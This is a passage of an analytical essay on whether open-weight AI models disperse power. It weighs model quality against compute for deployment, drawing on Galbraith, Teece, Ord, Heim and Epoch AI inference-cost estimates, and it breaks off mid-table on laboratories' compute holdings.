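# Open weights as a check on power: what compute, tooling, data, robots and capital add to a shared AI model

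## What open weights give, and what they leave out

Training an AI language model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns one piece of text into another. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model, as OpenAI does with its GPT models and Anthropic with Claude. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. A model published this way is an open-weight model, whether or not its training data and code are also public.

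Supporters of open weights often make a political case for them. If a few companies or governments hold the only capable models, everyone else uses AI on their terms, and publishing the weights seems to remove that dependence. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* described the stakes as the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". But weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and the download does not include the machines, tools, data and money needed to run them at scale. People publicly disagreed in 2026 about how much that matters.

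### One download, and what it lacks

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for writing software and carrying out long, multi-step office tasks, on 1 December 2026 (Amazon, 2026). Suppose a federation of consumer co-operatives downloads it to look for faults in the software its members rely on. The free licence lets the federation run, alter and redistribute the model and build it into commercial products, as long as the federation follows Amazon's acceptable-use policy.

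The federation now has a large file containing Ergo's 1.1 trillion weights. Amazon offers the weights at three levels of precision, which differ in how many bits each weight takes up. Lower precision saves memory but may reduce quality. The table combines the file sizes listed in eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* with the minimum hardware listed in Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, which Mint took from the documentation of SGLang, a program for running such models. A GPU is the kind of processor that does most AI computation. The GB300 belongs to Blackwell, a recent generation of NVIDIA's GPUs.

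| Version of Ergo | Approximate bits per weight | File size | Minimum hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 (the default) | 4 | 626 GB | 4 GB300 GPUs |
| MXFP8 | 8 | 1.17 TB | 8 Blackwell GPUs |
| BF16 | 16 | 2.22 TB | 16 GPUs |

The first thing the federation lacks is chips. During inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, the model processes text in tokens of roughly three quarters of an English word each. Ergo uses only 55 billion of its weights for any one token. Each layer contains 256 blocks of weights, called experts, and a token passes through eight of them plus one that all tokens share. This cuts the arithmetic more than the memory, because the next token may need a different eight. All the weights therefore have to stay in fast memory. Four GB300s, at 288 GB each, hold 1,152 GB, nearly twice the size of the default file. Much of the remaining memory holds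 a running record of the texts in progress.

Ergo is not unusually big for its class. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a French model of about the same size, and *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July, has 2.8 trillion weights. The largest open models no longer fit on one machine, according to NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (2026), which explains how to join two of the company's workstations to run a single model.

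Once the weights are in memory, the same chips can handle many requests at once. The federation can run as many copies of the model, each working on its own task, as its inference compute allows, meaning the chips, memory and electricity available for running models. Output grows almost in proportion to hardware. NVIDIA's Chinese-language benchmark page, *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, lists about 70,000 tokens a second for the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 on a server with eight GPUs and about 2.49 million on a system with 288 GPUs of the same generation, which is about 35 times the output from 36 times the chips.

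Software is a smaller obstacle. Ergo's download page gives one command to install vLLM, a free program for running models, a second to start it and a third to send it a request. But the model returns only text. To look for faults in a payroll system, the federation also needs a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model the right files, runs the tests it proposes, returns the results and repeats until the job is done. The federation need not write one, because Ergo works with existing coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Amazon's own Kiro, as Business Today reported in *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model*.

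After that, the gaps are harder to fill by downloading something. The federation needs its members' code and records, and people who can tell a real fault from a plausible false alarm. It also takes on jobs that a commercial provider would otherwise do, which *Amazon's Ergo Explained* (CIOL, 2026) lists as infrastructure, security and safeguards. Ergo handles only text, so any physical work needs machines or people. The federation may fine-tune Ergo, training it a little further on its own data, but it can't easily produce a successor. Amazon spent 11 months building the infrastructure behind Ergo and did the main training on large GPU clusters. Astral Codex Ten said that people who hold open weights today can use a frontier model but not improve on it.

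The federation could also rent access to the model instead of buying hardware. ModelIndex.ai, in *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026), counted nine providers selling access to Ergo two days after its release, the cheapest at $0.90 per million input tokens and $2.70 per million output tokens. On Amazon's own software tests, the model averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task. At those prices a small organisation can do a good deal of work. The federation would again depend on somebody else's machines, but it could choose among nine suppliers of the same model, which is much better than having one.

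### Two senses of countervailing power

The restraint that the federation might hope to exert is a form of what the American economist John Kenneth Galbraith called countervailing power. In *American Capitalism* (1952), he argued that giant firms were restrained by the people who sold to them or bought from them. Economists relied on competition to keep firms honest, but he thought it had largely stopped working in industries where a few giants sold most of the output and avoided undercutting one another. The central claim of his chapter on the subject, reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (Galbraith, 2001), is that countervailing power generates itself, because a firm with market power gives its workers, suppliers and customers a reason to organise in self-defence, and its profits give them something to win.

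Galbraith's clearest case was labour. As late as the early 1920s, American steel companies worked their men twelve hours a day and seventy-two hours a week, and a steelworker who objected could seldom move elsewhere. Galbraith argued that the steel union arose more from the companies' power than from any organiser's talent. By contrast, most farmers had little power over their workers and no monopoly gains worth fighting over, and farm unions hardly existed. The exception was California, where large growers did have such power and workers repeatedly tried to organise.

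Retailers did the same on behalf of shoppers. A chain store could promise one manufacturer all its business in return for a lower price, or keep a manufacturer guessing about the next order. As a last resort it could develop its own source of supply, as Sears did. An open-weight model gives even quite small buyers of AI something like their own source of supply. A company that can move its work to Ergo has less reason to accept whatever a closed provider charges.

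Galbraith acknowledged that countervailing power sometimes fails. It requires a minimum capacity to organise. American housebuilders, small and numerous, bought their materials in small lots at high prices from powerful suppliers and never developed significant countervailing power. It also fails when demand exceeds supply, because a seller with a queue of customers need not yield to any one of them. Both limits seem relevant to people who hold the same weights but have few chips, because they are many and scattered and are buying something that others also want badly. Galbraith's evidence was a broad pattern across industries rather than a statistical test, and in 2001 he conceded that he had perhaps carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme".

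All of this concerns bargaining power, but people who describe open weights as a check on power often mean stopping a company, a faction or a government from seizing political control. The two are easy to confuse. A union restrains a steel company because the company needs its labour, and a chain store restrains a manufacturer because the manufacturer needs its orders. Someone seizing a state may need much less from the people who want to stop him, especially if AI systems can replace the human supporters he would once have had to persuade. Nine hosts for Ergo may cut the price of inference by a tenth and do nothing to prevent a coup, while a newspaper with no market power may expose a plot in time to stop it.

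The analogy is also weaker where Galbraith was most optimistic, in his argument that restraint arises on its own. Steelworkers who organised could expect higher wages, but preventing a seizure of power protects everybody, including those who contributed nothing, so each weight holder has some reason to leave the effort to others. Galbraith's argument applies to open weights only if some other motive replaces higher wages.

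### Complementary assets

The economist David J. Teece's work on how firms profit from inventions helps explain why the missing items matter so much when the model itself is free. In his 1986 paper "Profiting from technological innovation", Teece asked why firms that invent something so often see others make the money from it. He answered in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, that know-how earns nothing alone. A firm has to combine it with complementary assets, such as manufacturing, distribution and after-sales service. If rivals can easily copy the know-how, the profit tends to go to whoever controls the assets that are hard to get.

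Assets differ in how closely they are tied to the innovation. A generic asset is general-purpose and needs no tailoring. Teece's example is a factory for running shoes, where most of the equipment is ordinary apart from the moulds for the soles. With a specialised asset, either the asset depends on the innovation or the innovation depends on the asset, but not both. When each depends on the other, Teece called the asset cospecialised, as with the repair shops that Mazda needed for its rotary engine. An innovator can usually hire generic assets by contract. Specialised ones are harder to obtain, because the owner has to invest in equipment that may be worthless if the partnership fails.

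The CAT scanner is his main case of an innovator that lost. The British firm EMI developed it from the work of its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield and introduced it in the United States in 1973. The scanner was much more sophisticated than the equipment hospitals were used to, and EMI was not set up to provide the training and servicing they needed. Technicare and General Electric could provide both. They already sold medical equipment and had a reputation for looking after it, and once the scanner was on the market they could take it apart and copy its essentials. General Electric began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon passed them both. Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention in October 1979, the same year that the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by another company.

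This is an illustration more than a test. Teece himself mentioned that new American rules on hospital spending shrank the market in 1977, and he thought EMI could probably have saved itself by going into partnership with a company such as Siemens. But the logic fits open weights closely, and in one respect better than it fits EMI, since nobody even has to reverse-engineer a model that its developer gives away. eTeknix read Amazon's motives in just this way: the money is in renting out servers, and a free model brings customers to them. (Amazon's stated reason is that customers wanted control over their AI.)

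Teece's argument needs two adjustments before it can be applied to power. First, he was explaining who makes a profit, and a party can be powerful without making one. Extending his argument to power is still reasonable because its starting point, that know-how is useless until someone combines it with other assets, holds for any purpose. Second, he took generic assets to be readily available almost by definition. A GPU is generic in his sense, since the chip that runs Ergo today can run Kimi tomorrow, but that does not make it plentiful. He used a separate word, "bottleneck", for a complementary asset in fixed supply, and an asset can be both generic and a bottleneck.

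### A thousand to one

A simple example lets us examine these assets one at a time. The two parties are a coalition of weight holders and a compute-rich actor, which might be a company, a government or a faction within one. Both run identical weights. The compute ratio R is the compute-rich actor's inference compute divided by the whole coalition's. Here R = 1,000, a round number chosen for illustration, not an estimate of the gap between any real pair.

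Suppose the model is Ergo and the coalition can keep 100 copies running. At Amazon's average of 14.3 minutes per task, each copy finishes about 100 software tasks a day, so the coalition finishes about 10,000 a day for about $14,000. The compute-rich actor runs 100,000 copies and finishes about 10 million tasks a day for about $14 million. If the work divides into separate tasks, this actor can do a year of the coalition's work in under nine hours. The extra copies don't make any single task finish sooner, and each copy is no more capable than the coalition's.

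In practice, open models have trailed the best closed ones by some months, about six by Astral Codex Ten's estimate. The example assumes equal weights only to isolate the effect of everything else.

The coalition can copy some of the missing assets, as it copied the weights, without depriving the original owner; a scaffold whose code is public is one example. It would have to buy others, which takes money and a willing seller, or assemble them from its members' separate holdings, which takes the kind of organisation that Galbraith's housebuilders never managed. Still others may stay with the stronger side whatever the coalition does. Whether identical weights restrain the compute-rich actor depends on which assets fall into this last group and on how much difference a thousandfold advantage in them makes.

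## Model quality or scale of deployment: two accounts of where AI power comes from

How much a thousandfold advantage in chips is worth depends on where the power of AI comes from. One view is that it comes from the quality of the model. A better model can do things that no number of copies of a weaker model can do, so a party with the best weights has most of what matters, and publishing those weights spreads power. The other view is that power comes from the scale of deployment, meaning how many copies a party can run and how long each copy can work on a problem, so publishing the weights leaves power with whoever owns the chips. Supporters of the two views argued in public in the summer of 2026, and most of them had a financial stake in the answer.

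### The case for quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated the two ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that greatly outperform people in almost every intellectual field. He described three forms such a machine might take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds organised so that together they far outperform any existing group or system. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter.

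Extra chips mostly supply the collective form, because they run more copies. Bostrom thought that large collectives did best on work that people can divide into parts and check separately, such as building a space shuttle or running a hamburger chain. He doubted that numbers would help everywhere. Marcel Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* in a cork-lined bedroom, and Bostrom asked whether an office building full of hack writers could have produced its equal. He expected a quality superintelligence to solve some problems that the other forms could not solve directly. (He added that any of the three could eventually build the others, so an advantage in numbers might in time become one in quality.)

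Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether a ministry's accounts conceal a payment. One copy of a model is enough if it can trace the money through the accounts, and running a thousand copies won't help if it can't. On a task like this, the newspaper's success depends almost entirely on the quality of the weights, and the ministry's larger stock of chips does little to keep the payment hidden.

Industry supporters of open weights have made similar arguments. In July 2026 a coalition that included NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and Microsoft's copy lists more than 200 signatories. The coalition was reacting to possible government action against open models. Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight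 AI ban* (2026), and the Trump administration was considering, among other options, sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it suspected of stealing American research through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

The signatories argued that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own, and that the resulting competition keeps the gains from AI widely shared. They added that if everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. On security, they wrote that defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities" when attackers use advanced AI. That claim is about model quality, and they didn't discuss whether defenders would also need comparable numbers of copies. But they also asked policymakers to expand startups' and researchers' access to compute, which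 is odd if the weights are nearly sufficient.

In August, the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that people he trusted had heard Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggest that the company might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense, as Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026). According to the Japanese site TechFeed's summary of an article in The Decoder, Baker also argued that society can respond to a dangerous technology only by either concentrating it in a few companies and politicians or spreading it as widely as possible. He thought history gave little reason to expect absolute power to look after people.

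Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, took Baker's side. He compared AI to the printing press and the internet, which made people more intelligent by improving their access to knowledge. He also argued that societies need AI systems with varied values for the same reason they need varied media. David Sacks, an investor and formerly Trump's AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would shut out Anthropic's rivals. He wrote that frontier AI (the most capable systems) is "too powerful to centralize".

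None of this shows that someone with the weights can restrain someone with a thousand times as many chips. Baker feared a single owner. Open weights prevent anyone from being the model's only owner, but they don't prevent anyone from owning most of the machines. Baker may want to solve the shortage of compute by building more, since The Tribune reported his worry that Amodei's warnings would encourage restrictions on data centres. LeCun's argument holds up better. Variety depends on how many independent systems people can consult, so a small newspaper running its own model adds to it even if the model can answer few questions. This added variety helps less against an actor running enough copies to drown the newspaper out.

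Baker also thought the matter was settled, because almost every major company except Anthropic had signed the letter. His own firm, Atreides Management, signed it, and many of the other signatories sell what Teece calls complementary assets. NVIDIA makes the chips, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out servers. Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI* pointed out that opposing curbs also protects Meta's work on open models. The signatories may well be right, but such a list is poor evidence that open weights disperse power.

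### The case for scale

Lennart Heim, a specialist in AI compute, made the argument for scale in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year but thought this would matter less than Americans feared. He compared AI compute to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make one excellent product by devoting its capacity to it, but it can't make many products. Similarly, a country with little compute can train a competitive model, since even American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train their best ones. But it will struggle to run that model for as many users, or support as many companies and experiments, as a country with more compute.

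Heim then compared AI systems to "virtual employees", whose number depends on an economy's compute. He put American compute at roughly ten times China's, so the United States could field proportionally more of these workers in drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research, and he expected the advantage to compound. However, a chart in the same commentary gives the United States 77% of compute capacity and China 12%, a ratio of a little over six to one.

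Although Heim was writing about rival countries with similar models, his reasoning applies just as well to parties with identical weights. Its weak point is the word "proportionally", because ten times as many workers produce ten times as much only if there is enough separate work for all of them. Heim was also defending American export controls on chips, which good Chinese models had seemed to discredit. Measuring leadership by total compute suits that purpose, but his factory comparison doesn't depend on the policy.

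In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considered the question in terms of the cost of running models. For years, developers had improved models mainly by spending more on pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. The developer paid for this once, and everyone who ran the finished model benefited. By late 2024, bigger pre-training runs were reportedly bringing only modest gains, while OpenAI's o1 did better on hard mathematics when it used more inference compute on each problem. Ord argued that if progress continued this way, the cost would move from the developer to the user, who would pay it again for every question.

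An open-weight model that needs vast amounts of inference is less attractive than an equally capable one that got its ability from pre-training. Ord concluded that such models would become less useful but also less dangerous, because malicious users would face the same inference bills. Stealing a closed model's weights would also become less worthwhile, because a thief running the model at anything like its owner's scale would spend far more on inference than the original training had cost.

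Inference that needs more compute would also reduce the number of copies the stronger side can run. Ord pointed out that if each task takes a hundred times the compute, the developer of a new model can put it to work on only 1% as many tasks. In the example of the coalition and the compute-rich actor, the coalition's 100 copies would become one and the actor's 100,000 would become 1,000. The ratio would still be a thousand to one, but the coalition would have only one copy left, and another hundredfold increase would leave it unable to do the job at all.

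Ord illustrated the change with Andy Warhol's remark that the President drinks the same Coca-Cola as everybody else. Cheap AI subscriptions had been a little like that, but by then OpenAI charged ten times as much for the version that used the most inference.

Ord's conclusion depends on where developers spend the extra compute. If they spend it during training, the ability ends up in the weights. His example was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Its neural network guided a search through possible moves, and DeepMind repeatedly trained the network to imitate the stronger play that the search produced. With search, the finished program had an estimated rating of 5,185, against the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the network was rated 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional. Someone with the weights but almost no compute would therefore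 have had a professional-level player, but would have lost practically every game to someone with the same weights and enough compute to search.

Ord had no obvious commercial stake and offered his analysis as a starting point. His scenario of ever more expensive deployment doesn't fit ordinary work in 2026 very well, since Ergo completes an average software task for $1.41. The American government also wouldn't have considered acting against open models if they had lost their importance. The scenario may still fit the hardest problems, on which a user can spend a thousand times the normal amount.

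*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about cost. The framework, by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, counts the diffusion of power among the benefits of open weights. It also says that the danger of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because the largest models take substantial compute and expertise to run and fine-tune. These two claims are hard to reconcile. If the cost of running a model keeps it from a poor criminal, it also keeps it from a poor newspaper, unless checking power takes much less compute than abusing it.

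Amodei drew the conclusion about power most directly in his reply to Baker on X on 15 August. He wrote that AI has a structural tendency to concentrate power, for reasons unrelated to regulation, and that open weights help a little, but "they simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips". He took these to be roughly the leading AI laboratories, perhaps along with hardware providers. He proposed rules to constrain those laboratories, and appealed to the example of the courts. He had hinted at the point in July, when he wrote that open-weight models "don't cost anything besides the compute needed to run them", a line that appears in The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*.

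Amodei traced the concentration to scaling laws, which *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) explains as the way a model's performance improves with the resources used to build it. This argument about model quality explains why the company with the most chips can train the best model, but publishing that model's weights removes the advantage until a better model exists. Amodei's conclusion that power then moves to the owners of chips also requires either that compute gives a large advantage in running a fixed model or that the same companies soon train a better one. He did not say which he meant, though Kahn read him as referring to both training and serving. Amodei's claim, which he qualified with "somewhat", is also milder than The Decoder's headline, which said that open models just shift power to whoever owns the chips.

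When Amodei writes about danger, he focuses on model quality. In July he agreed with the industry letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that a capable enough model could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years. A few copies of the model would be enough for that. His two positions are compatible if some attacks need very few copies and economic or political power needs a great many. Whether quality or scale matters more would then depend on the task.

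Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing that free rivals do little to spread power. It sells access to closed models, its annual revenue rate had reached $65 billion according to a Bloomberg story that Kahn cited, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Amodei's claim also places Anthropic among the companies where power collects, which is awkward for its chief executive to say. The claim also strengthens his case for keeping advanced chips out of China, a measure that would hurt NVIDIA, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had described China as a potential $50 billion market, as Mint noted.

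### A formula for the disagreement

A simple formula shows what the two sides disagree about:

W = q × N^a

W is the amount of useful work a party gets done in a given time, q is the quality of each copy and N is the number of copies. The exponent a measures the returns to adding copies. When a is 1, doubling the copies doubles the work. When a is 0.5, doubling the work takes four times as many copies, and when a is 0.2 it takes 32 times as many.

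If both parties have the same weights and the same compute for each copy, the compute-rich actor's work divided by the coalition's is (q × N₁^a) ÷ (q × N₂^a), where N₁ and N₂ are their numbers of copies. The q cancels, leaving (N₁ ÷ N₂)^a. Because N₁ ÷ N₂ is the compute ratio R, the actor's advantage is R^a. The table gives that advantage for R = 1,000 and for Heim's ratio of ten. Its last column assumes the weights differ and gives the number of copies a party needs to keep up with a model of ten times the quality.

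| Returns to adding copies (a) | Advantage when R = 1,000 | Advantage when R = 10 | Copies needed to offset a tenfold gap in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | about 32 | about 3.2 | 100 times as many |
| 0.2 | about 4 | about 1.6 | 100,000 times as many |

When the weights differ, the full advantage is the ratio of the two qualities multiplied by R^a. Publishing the best weights reduces the quality ratio to 1 and leaves R^a unchanged. This can still help a weaker coalition a great deal, because if its own model cannot do a task at all, its q for that task is zero and W stays at zero however large N becomes. With the better weights, the coalition may go from no chance to a disadvantage of four to one.

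Heim's claim that the United States can put its larger workforce to proportional use holds only if *a* is close to 1. The argument made by LeCun and the signatories of the letter doesn't require *a* to be zero, but the lower it is, the more equality the weights bring. The earlier example, with 10,000 software tasks a day for the coalition and 10 million for the compute-rich actor, assumed that *a* was 1. If *a* is 0.2, the actor does the equivalent of about 40,000 tasks a day, a lead that a well-organised coalition might tolerate.

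q cancels only if both sides give each copy the same compute, and the stronger side doesn't have to. It can run fewer copies and let each one reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. By Ord's rule of thumb, multiplying inference compute by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying pre-training compute by five (10^0.7). An actor who put its whole thousandfold compute advantage into one problem would therefore get, from the same weights, the performance of a model pre-trained with about 126 times the compute (10^2.1).

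Ord himself qualified the rule, noting that many ways of using more inference stop helping after a certain point, and that the gains are largest on tasks that have many steps or checkable answers, such as some mathematics and programming. The chips must also be divided between running more copies and giving each copy more compute. A thousandfold advantage in chips might allow a hundred times as many copies with ten times the compute each, but not a thousandfold increase in both.

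The formula also oversimplifies by treating a as one number. In a single dispute, a might be near 1 for reading a million documents and near 0.2 for deciding what to do about them. And W measures work, which is only loosely connected to power; for example, filing ten times as many legal briefs does not win ten times as many cases.

### What would favour each account

Companies with the most chips usually train the best models too, so comparing companies' chips with their influence won't settle much. A useful comparison holds either model quality or compute fixed. When a developer publishes weights, everyone can run the same model, so researchers can compare users with different amounts of compute on the same task. They can then estimate a in the formula by dividing the logarithm of the ratio of results by the logarithm of the ratio of copies. If a security team with a hundred times as many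 copies finds a hundred times as many genuine faults, a is 1, which supports Heim's view. If it finds ten times as many, a is 0.5. If it finds hardly any more than its smaller rival, because both quickly find the same faults, a is close to 0 and the weights mattered most.

The opposite test gives an older model increasing amounts of compute and compares it with a newer one. Scale can substitute for quality if the older model eventually catches up at an affordable cost. Tasks that the new model solves easily and the old one fails with any amount of compute support Bostrom's point about Proust and the hacks, but researchers must check whether a better way of using the extra compute would close the gap.

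If the United States gets several times more economic value from AI than China while their models remain about equal in quality, that would support Heim's argument. If China gets nearly as much value from a sixth or a tenth of the compute, then either a is low or something else, such as how quickly firms adopt AI, is limiting both countries. Silicon Valley's alarm at the performance of Kimi K3, a model from a country with much less compute, suggests that quality matters, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the model's low price was also part of the shock.

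Evidence about political power will be harder to get. If a small newsroom used an open-weight model to expose a scheme by an organisation with thousands of times its compute, that would show at least one kind of check on power needs few copies of a model. But nobody would know how many other schemes had gone unnoticed.

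## Inference compute: how many copies each side can run, and who owns the chips

The ratio R compares how much compute the two sides have, but a large operator usually also gets more out of each chip.

### From chips to copies

The chips must first hold the whole model in memory, as they do for Ergo. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), worked through the arithmetic for Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with 1 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, the weights fill 500 GB. (Kimi K3 takes up about three times as much. Its download is 1.56 TB, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.)

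Epoch AI assumed a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs (GB200s) with 13.4 TB of fast memory in total. The weights fill less than 4% of that. All copies running on the rack share one set of weights, so each new copy needs extra memory only for the record of its own text, about 280 MB for a prompt of 8,000 tokens.

The chips handle a request in two stages. First they read the prompt, processing all its tokens at once. This takes a lot of arithmetic, so reading speed depends mostly on how fast the chips calculate. Then they write the answer one token at a time, fetching the weights from memory again for each token. A single token needs little arithmetic, so writing speed depends mostly on how fast the chips can move data. The rack moves 576 TB a second, so fetching 500 GB of weights takes 0.87 milliseconds, and the 1,000 fetches for a 1,000-token answer take 0.87 seconds.

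But one fetch of the weights can serve many requests. If 500 people are waiting for their next token, the chips load the weights once and use them to calculate all 500 tokens. Engineers call this batching, and it is the main reason a busy server produces tokens more cheaply than a quiet one.

### What a half-empty server costs

Epoch AI's formula allows us to calculate how much more cheaply. For prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, a rack working on B requests at once needs these two amounts of time:

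Moving data: 869 + 0.5B milliseconds

Arithmetic: 1.5B milliseconds

The rack can read the next batch of prompts while it writes the current answers, so the slower of the two steps sets the pace. The steps take equally long at about 870 requests. Beyond that, extra requests only make everyone wait longer. The table applies the formula to emptier racks. A rack costs roughly the same per hour whether it is busy or not, so each token costs more as output falls.

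| Requests at once | Time per batch | Tokens written per second | Cost per token compared with a full rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 870 (full) | 1.31 seconds | 667,000 | 1 |
| 435 (half full) | 1.09 seconds | 400,000 | 1.7 times |
| 217 (a quarter full) | 0.98 seconds | 222,000 | 3 times |
| 87 (a tenth full) | 0.91 seconds | 95,000 | 7 times |

If the coalition has one half-full rack and the compute-rich actor has 1,000 full ones, the actor produces about 1,700 times as many tokens, although R is still 1,000.

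These figures are idealised. When Epoch AI compared its model with 111 benchmark runs on real hardware, it found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds at every step, which a full batch spreads over more users. Filling a rack therefore takes more than 870 requests in practice. Below about 100 requests, though, the penalty in the table is too high, because the chips don't have to load all of the model's experts.

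One advantage of long prompts for a small operator is that fewer requests fill a rack. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, about the average for coding agents, each request takes more computation, so the rack is full at about 130 requests instead of 870. A co-operative running a few hundred agents could therefore fill a rack, which it could never do with short questions.

Operators that need only a few copies fare worst, because they must still buy or rent enough chips to hold the whole model, which for Ergo means four GB300s. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the implied rental price of a B300, a close relative of that chip, at $10.85 an hour, so four would cost about $1,040 a day. At Amazon's average of $1.41 per software task, that would pay for about 740 tasks, the output of about seven copies working day and night. A federation that needs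 fewer than about seven copies would do better to pay a host, which can fill its servers with other customers' requests and so avoid most of the batching penalty.

Large operators also have advantages unrelated to idle time. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the open-weight models V3 and R1, spreads each model's experts over many servers, which an operator with one server can't do. Each GPU then handles only a few experts, but for many requests, which makes the batches larger and the answers faster. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) also notes that this makes the system more complicated and creates a lot of traffic between machines.

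Newer chips widen the gap again. *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*, by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, compares the cost of running DeepSeek R1 on two generations of NVIDIA hardware at the same speed for each user. A million tokens cost $0.082 on a GB200 rack and $0.59 on H100s, the previous generation. These figures are based on the prices the very largest buyers pay, so a small buyer of new racks would save less. Still, an organisation using second-hand H100s may pay about seven times as much per token as the owner of the newest racks.

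### One server and a thousand

DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of its own service in February 2025. Each server had eight H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with American export controls. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*, a server generated about 14,800 tokens a second, and each user received 20 to 22. Each server was therefore running about 700 copies of the model at once (14,800 divided by 21).

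That is too many, because DeepSeek used separate servers to read the prompts, each processing about 73,700 tokens a second. Over the day, the service read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, so on average about 95 servers were reading and 131 were writing. The total of roughly 227 matches DeepSeek's stated bill of $87,072 at $2 per GPU-hour. Dividing the day's output among all 227 servers gives about 8,600 tokens a second per server, enough for about 410 copies.

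In newer estimates from 2026, Epoch AI calculated how many tokens per second all the world's Blackwell racks, about 48,000 at the end of 2025, could generate with a model like Kimi K2.6. The table divides these totals by the number of racks, then by 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed Epoch AI treated as acceptable for a user.

| Hardware and workload | Tokens written per second | Copies on one | Copies on 1,000 |
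|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's eight-GPU server, 2025 | 8,600 | 410 | 410,000 |
| 72-GPU rack, prompts of 8,000 tokens | 420,000 | 12,000 | 12 million |
| 72-GPU rack, prompts of 25,000 tokens | 125,000 | 3,600 | 3.6 million |
| 72-GPU rack, prompts of 128,000 tokens | 10,000 | 300 | 300,000 |

The number of copies falls by a factor of 40 between the short prompts and the long ones. Agents working on large jobs accumulate text, and coding sessions easily reach hundreds of thousands of tokens. DeepSeek's 410 copies are an optimistic figure for agents because the text preceding each token DeepSeek generated averaged only 4,989 tokens, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*.

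The last row, however, is probably too low for agents. Epoch AI treated every prompt as new text, but an agent mostly rereads what it has just read, and a server can store that work and reuse it. DeepSeek reused stored work for 56% of its input. This is another advantage for large operators because, as SemiAnalysis explained, doing it well means moving stored work between machines and sending each conversation to the machine that already holds its history. The estimates are also somewhat uncertain because the largest benchmark runs Epoch AI used to calibrate them involved much less than a full rack.

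### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI compares different kinds of chip by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. By this measure, it estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in chips it designs itself.

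Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, or about a million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That is fewer than OpenAI alone used. The five American companies owned about 14 times as much as all Chinese companies combined, a wider gap than the tenfold one that Heim described. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, though Epoch AI doubted that smuggling came close to closing the gap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) gives China a larger share, citing 2025 data that put about 15% of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in China and three-quarters in the United States. Those data go by where the machines are rather than who owns them, and cover only large clusters, which may explain much of the difference.

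The companies that run the best models often use chips owned by other companies. The next table gives the compute that five leading laboratories used for research, training and inference combined in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Laboratory | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of its chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others |
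| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
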